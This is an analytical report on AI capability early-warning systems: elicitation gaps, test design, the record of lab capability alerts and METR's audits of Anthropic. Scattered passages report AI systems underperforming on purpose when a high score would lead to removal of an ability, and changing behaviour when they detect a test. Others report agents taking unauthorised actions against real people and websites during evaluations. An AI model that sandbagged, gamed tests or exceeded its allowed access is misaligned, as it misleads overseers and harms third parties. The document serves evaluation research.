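Models that nobody has trained to hide anything also score higher when testers work harder. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in the first test and its score with better tools, prompts or training, or more compute. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 case in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with strong elicitation. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR found in 2024 that on some tasks the elicitation gap was much larger than the difference between successive versions of a model.

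AISI's *More compute, more capability* allows the gap to be converted into time. AISI gave models hacking challenges and estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which they would succeed 80% of the time. For the strongest models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased that length from about 2 hours to 14. With the smaller budget, the length had been doubling every 4.7 months, so

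gap in months = 4.7 × log₂(14 / 2) = 13.

AISI also found that progress over the past year looked about 60% faster when it tested all the models with the larger budget. That would mean a doubling about every 2.9 months and a gap of eight months.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), an older review, gives similar figures using a different method. It estimated how much extra training compute would have improved a model as much as each new tool or technique did. Most matched the gain from more than a 5x increase in training compute, and some from more than 20x. The table converts these figures using growth in effective compute of 9x a year for the slower pace and 81x a year for the faster.

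| Improvement after the first test | Gap at the slower pace | Gap at the faster pace |
|---|---|---|
| Larger budget, strongest models (2 hours to 14) | 13 months | 8 months |
| Larger budget, one recent model (40 minutes to 4 hours) | 12 months | 8 months |
| Technique worth 5x training compute | 9 months | 4 months |
| Technique worth 20x training compute | 16 months | 8 months |

At the slower pace, a 6x safety buffer lasts 9.8 months. A single technique that gives a 5x gain would cut that to one month. A developer that tests with a small budget and doesn't allow for the gap could believe it has most of a year left when an attacker with a larger budget could already use the dangerous ability. The first test may show no sign of the problem. No model completed AISI's simulation of a long cyberattack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, until it had a budget of at least 30 million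 tokens.

The gap isn't always large. On a health benchmark, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the specialised tools made by Anthropic and OpenAI did not give Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 longer time horizons than METR's standard agent software did. So a tester who already uses good tools may gain little from changing them. But a score that stops rising doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that the design of the test can also cause this.

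Some of the gap appears only after release. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can't predict everything that outsiders will build around a model, and that some outsiders have resources the developer lacks, such as classified data or special equipment. They suggest that testers ask what someone with given resources could get from the model in a given time, instead of looking for the model's limit. This makes the result easier to use as a warning, because the developer can state which attackers the test covers. Someone still has to revise the answer as computing gets cheaper.

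### When a model recognises the test

A model that knows it is being tested can score below its ability if it has a reason to do badly. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an arithmetic test, along with a document from which it could learn that a high score would lead its developers to remove its arithmetic ability. It got 34% right. In another version, a low score would lead to the removal, and it got 99% right.

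Developers report signs of this awareness in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In its September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of one set of automated test conversations. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, it misbehaved more often in some cases. These tests measured behavior, so they don't show that any dangerous-capability score was too low, but they help explain why outsiders such as METR doubt how much Anthropic's alignment tests can rule out.

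Counting how often a model says it suspects a test is a poor way to correct its capability score. A model can represent something internally without saying it, and *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) treats what a model represents and what it says separately. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models' ability to spot a test was only weakly linked to whether they changed their behaviour, although it examined the change in behaviour closely in only one model. A developer therefore can't use a benchmark of how well models recognise tests, such as *EvalDetectBench* (2026), to work out how many points to add to a capability score.

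Testers try to make their tests look like real work and read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. They can also alter its internal activity during the test. Hua, Qin, Marks and Nanda (2025) checked this method with a planted signal. They trained a model to write code in a particular style when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity. The model wrote as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. Training on demonstrations could also help, but Taylor and colleagues warn that a model might perform well wherever it detects training and keep underperforming elsewhere.

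### A blind trial for a company's warning system

These studies test single methods, mostly on one model at a time. An outside body, such as a government institute, could use the same approach to test a company's whole warning system, including how long an alert takes to reach someone who can act. The planted ability should be harmless, such as coding in an invented programming language, so that the trial doesn't create a dangerous model.

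The examiner would prepare 60 series of models, with six versions in each. The company's testers would receive one version of a series each week, as if it were a model still in training. The ability would pass the alert threshold in 30 of the series, at a version chosen at random, and never in the other 30. Some models should show the ability openly, some only with good tools or a large budget, and some should hold it back.

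| Role | Who | Task | What they don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner | Independent researchers | Build the series and prove that each planted ability is there | Which methods the testers will use |
| Testers | The company's usual evaluation team | Test each version with their normal time, tools and budget, and give a probability that it has crossed | Which series contain a crossing, how many do, and when |
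| Recipient | The person who would act on a real alert | Record when each alert arrives | The same as the testers |
| Referee | A third organisation | Hold the sealed answers, enforce the rules and score the results | Nothing |

Before the first delivery, the referee would seal the list of crossings, the proof of each ability, the testers' alert threshold and the deadline for a timely alert. The referee could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match if the file changed, so outsiders could check that nobody had edited the answers.

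The referee would report the share of crossings that had no timely alert, the share of alerts issued when no crossing had occurred, and the delay from when the version that crossed was delivered to when the recipient got the alert. The referee would score the testers' weekly probabilities by squared error, which gives the testers no reason to exaggerate. The referee could also use those probabilities to draw an AMOC curve and see whether a different alert threshold would have worked better.

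If all 30 crossings produced timely alerts, the result would support the claim that the detector catches nine in ten. If 27 did, the true share could be as low as 76%, at 95% confidence. Both figures assume that the cases are independent, so the examiner should start from several models rather than make 60 variants of one.

The trial needs 360 tests, which is practical for automated evaluations but not for those in which biologists grade the answers. A smaller trial with ten crossings could still expose a badly broken system, but it couldn't show that a system works well. Even if all ten alerts came on time, the miss rate could still be 26%.

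The testers would probably learn that a trial was under way, which could change how they work. In AISI's game, the testers expected the models to be stronger than a small reference model they had for comparison. One of the models, Yew, was a disguised copy of that reference model, and the testers grew suspicious when it did no better. The referee should therefore mix ordinary models into the deliveries and compare the hours testers spend during the trial with the hours they spend on real releases.

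### Planted and natural abilities

A detector can do better on planted dangers without detecting real ones any sooner. Zheng and colleagues compared a method that used years of past health data with one that used only the previous week. With false alarms on 1% of days, the method using years of data detected planted flu outbreaks 5 to 16 days sooner. In the real flu wave of summer 2009, both methods raised their first correct alarm on the same day, although the one using years of data raised more correct alarms over the summer. *Building test data from real outbreaks for evaluating detection algorithms* explains that results depend on an outbreak's shape, size and duration, and that realistic examples are hard to obtain.

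For AI, nobody knows whether tests with planted signals overestimate or underestimate how well testers would detect a model that really hides an ability. The examiners at AISI trained their models directly to underperform, so the models had no need to reason about it. A model that began hiding an ability without being trained to might have to plan how, and testers could perhaps read the plan. But it might also adapt to their methods and resist them, which would make it harder to expose than the models in the game.

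The difficulty also depends on the examiner's skill. In a practice round with simpler models, the AISI testers caught one of the two models that were hiding abilities, became moderately suspicious of the other and accused none of the harmless ones. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) found that earlier planted abilities were easy to recover but a newer one was far harder to recover.

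The referee should therefore publish results separately for each level of difficulty. If a company's testers miss an ability that a model shows openly, the warning system has a serious fault, whatever natural abilities are like. Misses in the hardest cases are weaker evidence of a fault, because natural abilities may never be so well hidden. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the testers can detect dangers nobody thought to plant.

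## The dated record of AI capability alerts since 2025

AI companies have raised a few real capability alerts since 2025. The companies have published enough dates for a partial timeline of each, but because these dangers weren't planted as a test, there is no sealed list of answers to check the alerts against. The table covers two alerts about help with biological weapons and two about hacking.

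| | Claude Opus 4 (biology) | ChatGPT agent (biology) | GPT-5.3-Codex (hacking) | Claude Mythos Preview (hacking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warning beforehand | February 2025 | February 2025 | November 2025 | None specific to this model |
| Model existed inside the company | Not public | Not public | Not public | By 24 February 2026; first date not public |
| Tests run | Not public | Not public | Not public | Mostly March 2026; exact dates not public |
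| Alert declared internally | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Alert announced | 22 May 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Safeguards active | 22 May 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 5 February 2026 | 7 April 2026 (access for selected partners only) |
| Public release | 22 May 2025 | 17 July 2025 | 5 February 2026 | No general release |
| Comparable ability elsewhere | Possibly April 2025 (OpenAI's o3) | Possibly May 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | Not established | GPT-5.5 was close to an early version by June 2026; no public date for the stronger version |

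Most of the known dates are launch dates. For the first three models, the company announced the alert, the safeguards and the release together, so outsiders can't tell how long the company took to act on a worrying test result. Neither company has said when any of the four models first had the capability during training, so outsiders can't calculate the detection lag for any of them.

### The biology alerts of 2025

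Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic launched under its stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. These included filters to block help with biological and similar weapons, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these safeguards, but its policy required them for any model it couldn't show was far enough below the capability threshold.

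When Anthropic launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, in February 2025, it decided that the model didn't need the stricter safeguards but that models in the near future might. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it chose to prepare them in advance. This general warning came about three months before Claude Opus 4 launched, and the safeguards were ready at launch. This is probably the best example so far of a company using early notice as its policy intended.

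Eight weeks later, OpenAI raised its own biology alert for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and operate a computer. The test results were mixed. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI treats the system as "High" in biology but acknowledges that it has no "definitive evidence" that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 350 questions on failed virology experiments | No better than earlier models, though every model beat the average human score of 40% |
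| Fixing errors in published laboratory procedures | The best score yet, but below the median expert's 42% |
| Laboratory knowledge that is hard to find in print | Every model beat 63%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile; none beat the experts' consensus score of 80% |
| Ten very hard biology questions | Four right, against an average of 1.5 for o3, an earlier OpenAI model |

OpenAI argued that each recent gain looked minor, but that several together could put a model over the threshold. Unlike an inspector who uses a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, it didn't say what total would cross that threshold.

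OpenAI also described its previous models as "already on the cusp" of High. In February 2025, when it launched its deep research tool, it had warned that its models were close to the threshold and would probably cross it soon. Outside testers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that ChatGPT agent performed at roughly o3's level except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. OpenAI had been selling access to o3 since April without a High classification. If a better test showed that o3 was already over the threshold, OpenAI's alert would have come three months late.

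### OpenAI's first "High" in hacking

OpenAI also gave a general warning before its first hacking alert. When it launched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it said it expected models to cross the High threshold for cybersecurity "in the near future", and it repeated this for GPT-5.2-Codex. The alert came with the next model in the series, GPT-5.3-Codex, two to three months after the first warning.

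OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains the decision in more detail than the biology card does. The company used three tests, each with a "canary threshold" that serves as an alert threshold. If a model passes all three, OpenAI can no longer rule out that it is High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass them all.

GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI measures by asking models to break into flawed web applications. It succeeded in 87% of attempts, and the newer model succeeded in 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three attempts out of 102, which could easily be chance. The gain was larger in simulated attacks on whole networks, from 8 scenarios out of 15 to 12. But the newer model solved none of the challenges in a harder test by the security company Irregular. If the consistency test was what separated the two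 models, chance could have moved the alert to a different release.

OpenAI also expressed different levels of certainty in its public statements. According to Fortune (2026), the company wrote in a blog post that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "our first model that hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. Someone scoring the alert later could count it as a crossing based on Altman's post, or as a precaution based on the system card.

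### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic has published more of the timeline for Claude Mythos Preview than for Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. Tests then showed that the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would offer the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and patch flaws in important software.

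The public alert therefore came 42 days after wide internal use began. In the meantime, Anthropic's public statements described an older model. On 24 February it also published a new safety policy and its first risk report, in which the most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. In March, when its staff were already using the successor to Opus 4.6, the company wrote, accurately, that Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them".

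*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 had produced a working exploit from flaws in the Firefox browser twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181. In another test, Anthropic ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5, full control of the program, on ten targets.

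Anthropic says in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, the company concluded that catastrophic risks remained low, though it was less confident than before about the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An auditor who counted only formal threshold crossings would record no alert for the model that worried the company most. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report still did not include hacking among the main threats, an omission that the blogger thezvi called odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

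### How large the leap was

The fullest outside estimate is in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published by the research group Epoch AI on 11 June 2026. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into a single index and compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

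A company that planned by the trend line would have expected this level of skill around November 2026. If its safeguards took six months to build, it would have started building them in May 2026, a month after Anthropic's partners received the model. The interval puts the expected date anywhere from July 2026 to May 2027.

Epoch AI could see the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 clearly only in hindsight. Both models scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, so they looked alike. Harder benchmarks came out later. Some testers had also used an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Anthropic's partners received a much stronger one. A log of alerts would need to record the version tested as well as the model's name.

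Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic's alert was well founded for writing exploits, which worried the company more than finding flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to write exploits as one of the main reasons for the restricted rollout.

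### Had earlier tests or forecasts signalled it?

Models' hacking ability had been improving quickly for two years. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that their success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen to 50%, from just over 10% in early 2024. In November 2025, OpenAI told the public to expect models at its "High" capability level soon. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points to models' sophisticated abilities throughout 2025 and a "notable jump" with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described the model as a step up in a field that was "already rapidly improving".

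In *Claude Mythos #3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the model didn't break the trend once we account for its larger size and the time since the last big model. But he considers the renewed ability to build larger models itself a break. On this view, the best early sign would have been the size of the training run. Anthropic knew this months before any test, but outsiders did not.

The direct test of exploit writing gave very little warning. Opus 4.6 had a success rate near 0% without human help, and a score that low can't show whether the ability is one model away or five. The crash test had easier levels, which might have shown gradual progress, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 got almost the same results on it. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that the ability emerged from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. An early-warning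 test for hacking may therefore also need to track those general skills.

So there were good reasons to expect better hacking models in 2026, but none of these signals showed how large this leap would be or when it would come. The signs in training came closest, and they led Anthropic to act before wide internal use of the model. But those signs concerned the model's general ability, and Anthropic was worried about damage to its own systems.

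### The zone of ambiguity

In the February post introducing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". It had expected a model to cross a threshold visibly, giving it evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, models came close to the thresholds and the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed them, a situation it called the "zone of ambiguity".

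Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't establish that the risk is high, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. OpenAI had the same problem with ChatGPT agent. Seven experts who tried the system thought it could substantially help people with laboratory experience, but found that it still made errors that could delay even a semi-experienced person by months.

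A quick test can rule out danger only while models fail it. GPT-4o, released in 2024, already beat the average human score on OpenAI's virology test, so by mid-2025 another pass on that test could not help establish when models crossed the danger threshold.

Laboratory trials measure the ability more directly, but they are slow. Anthropic supported a large one and says the results remain ambiguous, especially because stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. If a trial takes six months from the choice of model to the result, effective compute grows 3x in that time at the slower rate used earlier (9x a year) and 9x at the faster rate (81x a year). Growth of 9x exceeds the early policies' entire 6x safety buffer.

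A slow trial can still confirm an alert, because if an old model gave novices real help, a stronger model almost certainly does too. A negative result is much less useful, since it doesn't show that the newer model is safe. Active Site's trial used models from about the same time as Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, and found no measurable help for novices. This is some evidence that Anthropic and OpenAI raised their biology alerts before the danger was real, but it doesn't show whether the models of 2026 have crossed the threshold.

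Trials could also make the quick tests more informative. If researchers run the quick tests on each model used in a trial, they can learn which scores tend to go with real help in the laboratory. They would need several trials, with models of different strength, before a developer could set an alert threshold from the results.

### When testers could not test fully

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems during a hacking evaluation, and they stopped the test runs within an hour. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, AI agents with internet access had taken unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no resulting harm. The activity had begun on 25 July, about three days before staff noticed it.

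AISI had allowed internet access because a real attacker would have it. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved, so in effect it had no early warning that its own safeguards needed updating.

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations while it tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed its test designs. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident, AISI said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation activity. AISI estimates that the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 2.9 to 4.7 months, depending on the testing budget. At those rates, that length would have grown by 37–67% during the pause.

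OpenAI's alert that it could not rule out the Critical level in hacking for Astra came during those nine weeks. The public record doesn't show whether the pause kept AISI from testing that model, but AISI, its country's main independent tester, had stopped its most dangerous evaluations in the same month that OpenAI most needed a second opinion.

Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, reported that OpenAI was also tightening its rules for testing the model in response to the Astra alert. This is a sensible precaution, but it can delay the tests that would reveal the next danger.

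In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A model that can't reach the internet can't download tools or look up recent flaws, so it may score below its true ability. Treating Anthropic's scores from this period as a separate series would help avoid mistaking the change in test conditions for a slowdown.

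While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the system apparently changed and began answering after a single short step of reasoning. On some tests, its scores fell below o3's. Without the testers' note about the change, a reader might have concluded that ChatGPT agent was weaker than o3.

Even an uninterrupted test may be too easy by the time it is ready. In December 2026, Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had ever built. When a model solves a test the first time it is used, testers learn only that the ability emerged earlier.

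### How early were the alerts?

There is no proof that any of the four alerts came before the ability existed. The two biology alerts may have come first, if the laboratory trial's result holds for other tasks. The GPT-5.3-Codex alert can't be classified because OpenAI doesn't know whether the model had the High ability. The public alert for Mythos Preview clearly came after the ability, because Anthropic had already seen the model write the exploits. Similarly, the Astra alert followed test results from an existing model.

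The record is much better when measured against public release. Three alerts came on the day of release with the safeguards already working, and in the fourth case Anthropic withheld the model. For three of the four, the company had also warned the public in general terms two to five months earlier, but these warnings gave no date or probability, so nobody could have scored them as forecasts.

Four successes out of four are still weak evidence. Even if the cases were independent, the true failure rate could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. The list was also compiled from alerts, so it omits any misses and most models that companies use only internally. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report describes an internal model that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview) and that the company doesn't plan to release, so there would be no alert at release.

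### Do precautionary alerts count as a success?

Supporters of the companies' approach would say that the missing dates hardly matter, because a developer that adds safeguards before it is sure it needs them has achieved the purpose of an early-warning system. In *Risky Business*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence. Anthropic also argues that acting early gave it time to develop and refine its safeguards before they were essential.

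Adopting stricter safeguards without waiting for proof makes sense as a way to protect the public, because proof would have required a laboratory trial or an attack. Anthropic also says the safeguards proved feasible at a reasonable cost, so a false alarm was tolerable.

This record is much weaker evidence that the tests give early warning, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has established whether its alerts were right. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might remove the safeguards if it found that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold. Nine months later it still reported substantial uncertainty about whether its models had passed their thresholds. In August 2026, OpenAI was still treating its new models as High in both biology and hacking. This is in effect the permanent alarm from the Molchan diagram. An alert can't count as a hit or a false alarm if the company never decides whether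 it was correct, though leaving the safeguards on may well be right.

The companies could partly settle whether the 2025 alerts came early or late by retesting their stored models with better tests. If Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent score below the threshold and a later model scores above it, the alerts were early, and the models' dates would show by how much. If Claude Sonnet 3.7 or o3 scores above it, the alerts were late, however cautious they seemed at the time.

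Precaution also depends on having a safeguard ready, and Anthropic warns that one may not exist for the next levels of danger. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights as "currently not possible". Without that safeguard, a company that reaches such a level would have to hold the model back, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but this would not protect the weights from theft.

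## Outside reviews with access to company evidence

Many of the dates missing from the public record are in company files, where a reviewer with access can look for them. METR's reviews of Anthropic are the closest thing so far to an audit of an AI warning claim. The most revealing dispute concerns the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic worries about this ability partly because it could bring on all the other dangers very quickly, shortening the warning time for each.

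### What the threshold requires

Under its policy, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. In the first, its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. In the second, progress accelerates dramatically, which Anthropic defines by three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest such rate it has sustained over at least three generations of models.
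- Automated research is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress will probably accelerate even more.

Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July. In the July revision, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly sped up research but other factors slowed it down by as much, so that overall progress stayed constant.

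### Four months of statements

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covered the company's models as of 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic concluded that it had not yet met the threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with a private one that METR read. Anthropic acknowledged in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

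METR used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It considered "roughly two" more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". The measurements can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the public wording was firmer than the evidence supported, much like the opening of the 1995 missile estimate. Anthropic did publicly acknowledge some doubt, writing that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reported.

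| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July | Anthropic revises the definition of the threshold |
| 15 July | Cut-off date for the models in the August report |
| 12 August | METR starts work with Anthropic's internal data |
| 14 August | Anthropic publishes the report and says it has not met the threshold |
| 29 October | METR's access ends |
| Early November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
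| 5 November | METR says the July models had plausibly crossed it already |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low. But METR found it plausible that those models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Five days later, in an amended version of its US filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

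The two statements almost certainly concern the same threshold. Anthropic's policy has only one threshold for automated research, though it mentions that adding earlier ones might be sensible. METR's disagreement with the August report was also about the factor of two. The phrase "early warning" fits too, since Anthropic wrote in 2024 that skill at AI research might be an early warning sign of automated research in other fields.

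If Anthropic's models crossed the threshold on 15 July, 118 days passed before the company said so publicly. At the faster growth rate used earlier, 81x a year, effective compute grows about fourfold in that time, compared with a total safety buffer of 6x in Anthropic's 2023 policy.

Slow testing can't explain most of this delay. Anthropic had acknowledged in the private report that it might already have exceeded the factor of two, and 88 of the 118 days came after it released the public version. Someone who read only the public version would have thought the company hadn't yet exceeded that factor, when its own staff weren't sure.

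In Anthropic's defence, a doubling in the rate of progress has no obvious starting date, because measuring a rate takes several models and several months. METR said only that an earlier crossing was plausible, and Anthropic may have been right in August that it hadn't happened.

The words "observe or expect" make the crossing even harder to date, because it may depend on when Anthropic's staff came to expect a doubling. The Rumsfeld Commission's five-year period also began with a decision that outsiders couldn't see. An auditor would need Anthropic's dated internal forecasts to determine when such a crossing happened.

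### The acceleration study

METR did see some forecasts as part of the evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which it published on the same day as its review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the study for just over eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though METR got more access than it had expected. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

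Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The table shows how much the answer depends on the method. The last column gives how long a 6x safety buffer would last if effective compute previously grew 9x a year and its growth has since sped up as much as the index has.

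| Analysis | Pace compared with before | Length of a 6x buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 1x | 9.8 months |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) | 5.2 months (6.5 to 3.5) |
| Same data, other assumptions | 1.1x to 2.9x | 8.9 to 3.4 months |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4x | 7.0 months |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2x; 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it | 4.9 months (7.5 to 3.3) |

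The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty varies. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the wider range, 1.1x to 2.9x, is the fairer guide to what the benchmarks can show.

METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4x when it included other developers' models. The index may have understated the scores of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was. Anthropic's threshold requires progress at double its fastest sustained rate, so a figure measured against a slow period could exceed 2 without meeting the threshold.

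Access to unreleased models clearly changed the result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept its old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The newer internal models make that explanation much less likely. Adding them raised the estimate to 1.9x, from roughly 1.7x in an earlier Anthropic system card. METR could also date each internal model by the day most of Anthropic's staff got access to it. Outsiders have had no such date for most of the models behind past alerts.

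METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and the causes simply add up, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's contribution. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One employee told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

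Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Faster progress on those tasks may not carry over to open-ended research, so METR limited its main conclusion to "well-specified tasks".

### Staff speed as an earlier signal

The capability index shows an acceleration only after it has produced better models. Changes in how fast researchers work should show up sooner. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster they would have to be to double the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the redacted evidence. Her argument is easiest to follow with the figures that Anthropic uses as an illustration:

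1. To double the pace, effective compute has to grow 81x a year instead of 9x. If computing power still grows 3x, algorithms have to improve 27x instead of 3x. Since 27 is 3³, algorithmic progress is three times as fast as before.
2. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, the speed of discovery rises with the square root of the work done. Tripling it without extra computing power takes nine times the work.
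3. The easiest ideas run out first, so the researchers need a further increase just to maintain the new pace.

Under a range of assumptions, Cotra estimates 4 to 9 times the work at the start, and perhaps 10 times by now. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff used emoji votes to estimate that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. The two figures are close, but Cotra's depends on a very simple model of research, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

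If Cotra's reasoning is roughly right, Anthropic could set an alert for when AI lets staff work four times as fast. Algorithmic progress would then be twice as fast but overall progress only 1.5 times as fast, so the alert would come before overall progress doubled. Anthropic would need a much better measure of staff speed than a poll, such as timing staff on comparable tasks with and without AI.

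Cotra concluded from the study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her article appeared on 6 November, four days before Anthropic announced that it had.

### What earlier reviews had found

METR had already criticised Anthropic's evidence on automated research that spring. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied heavily on a survey of 16 staff because the models had reached the top of some of its tests.

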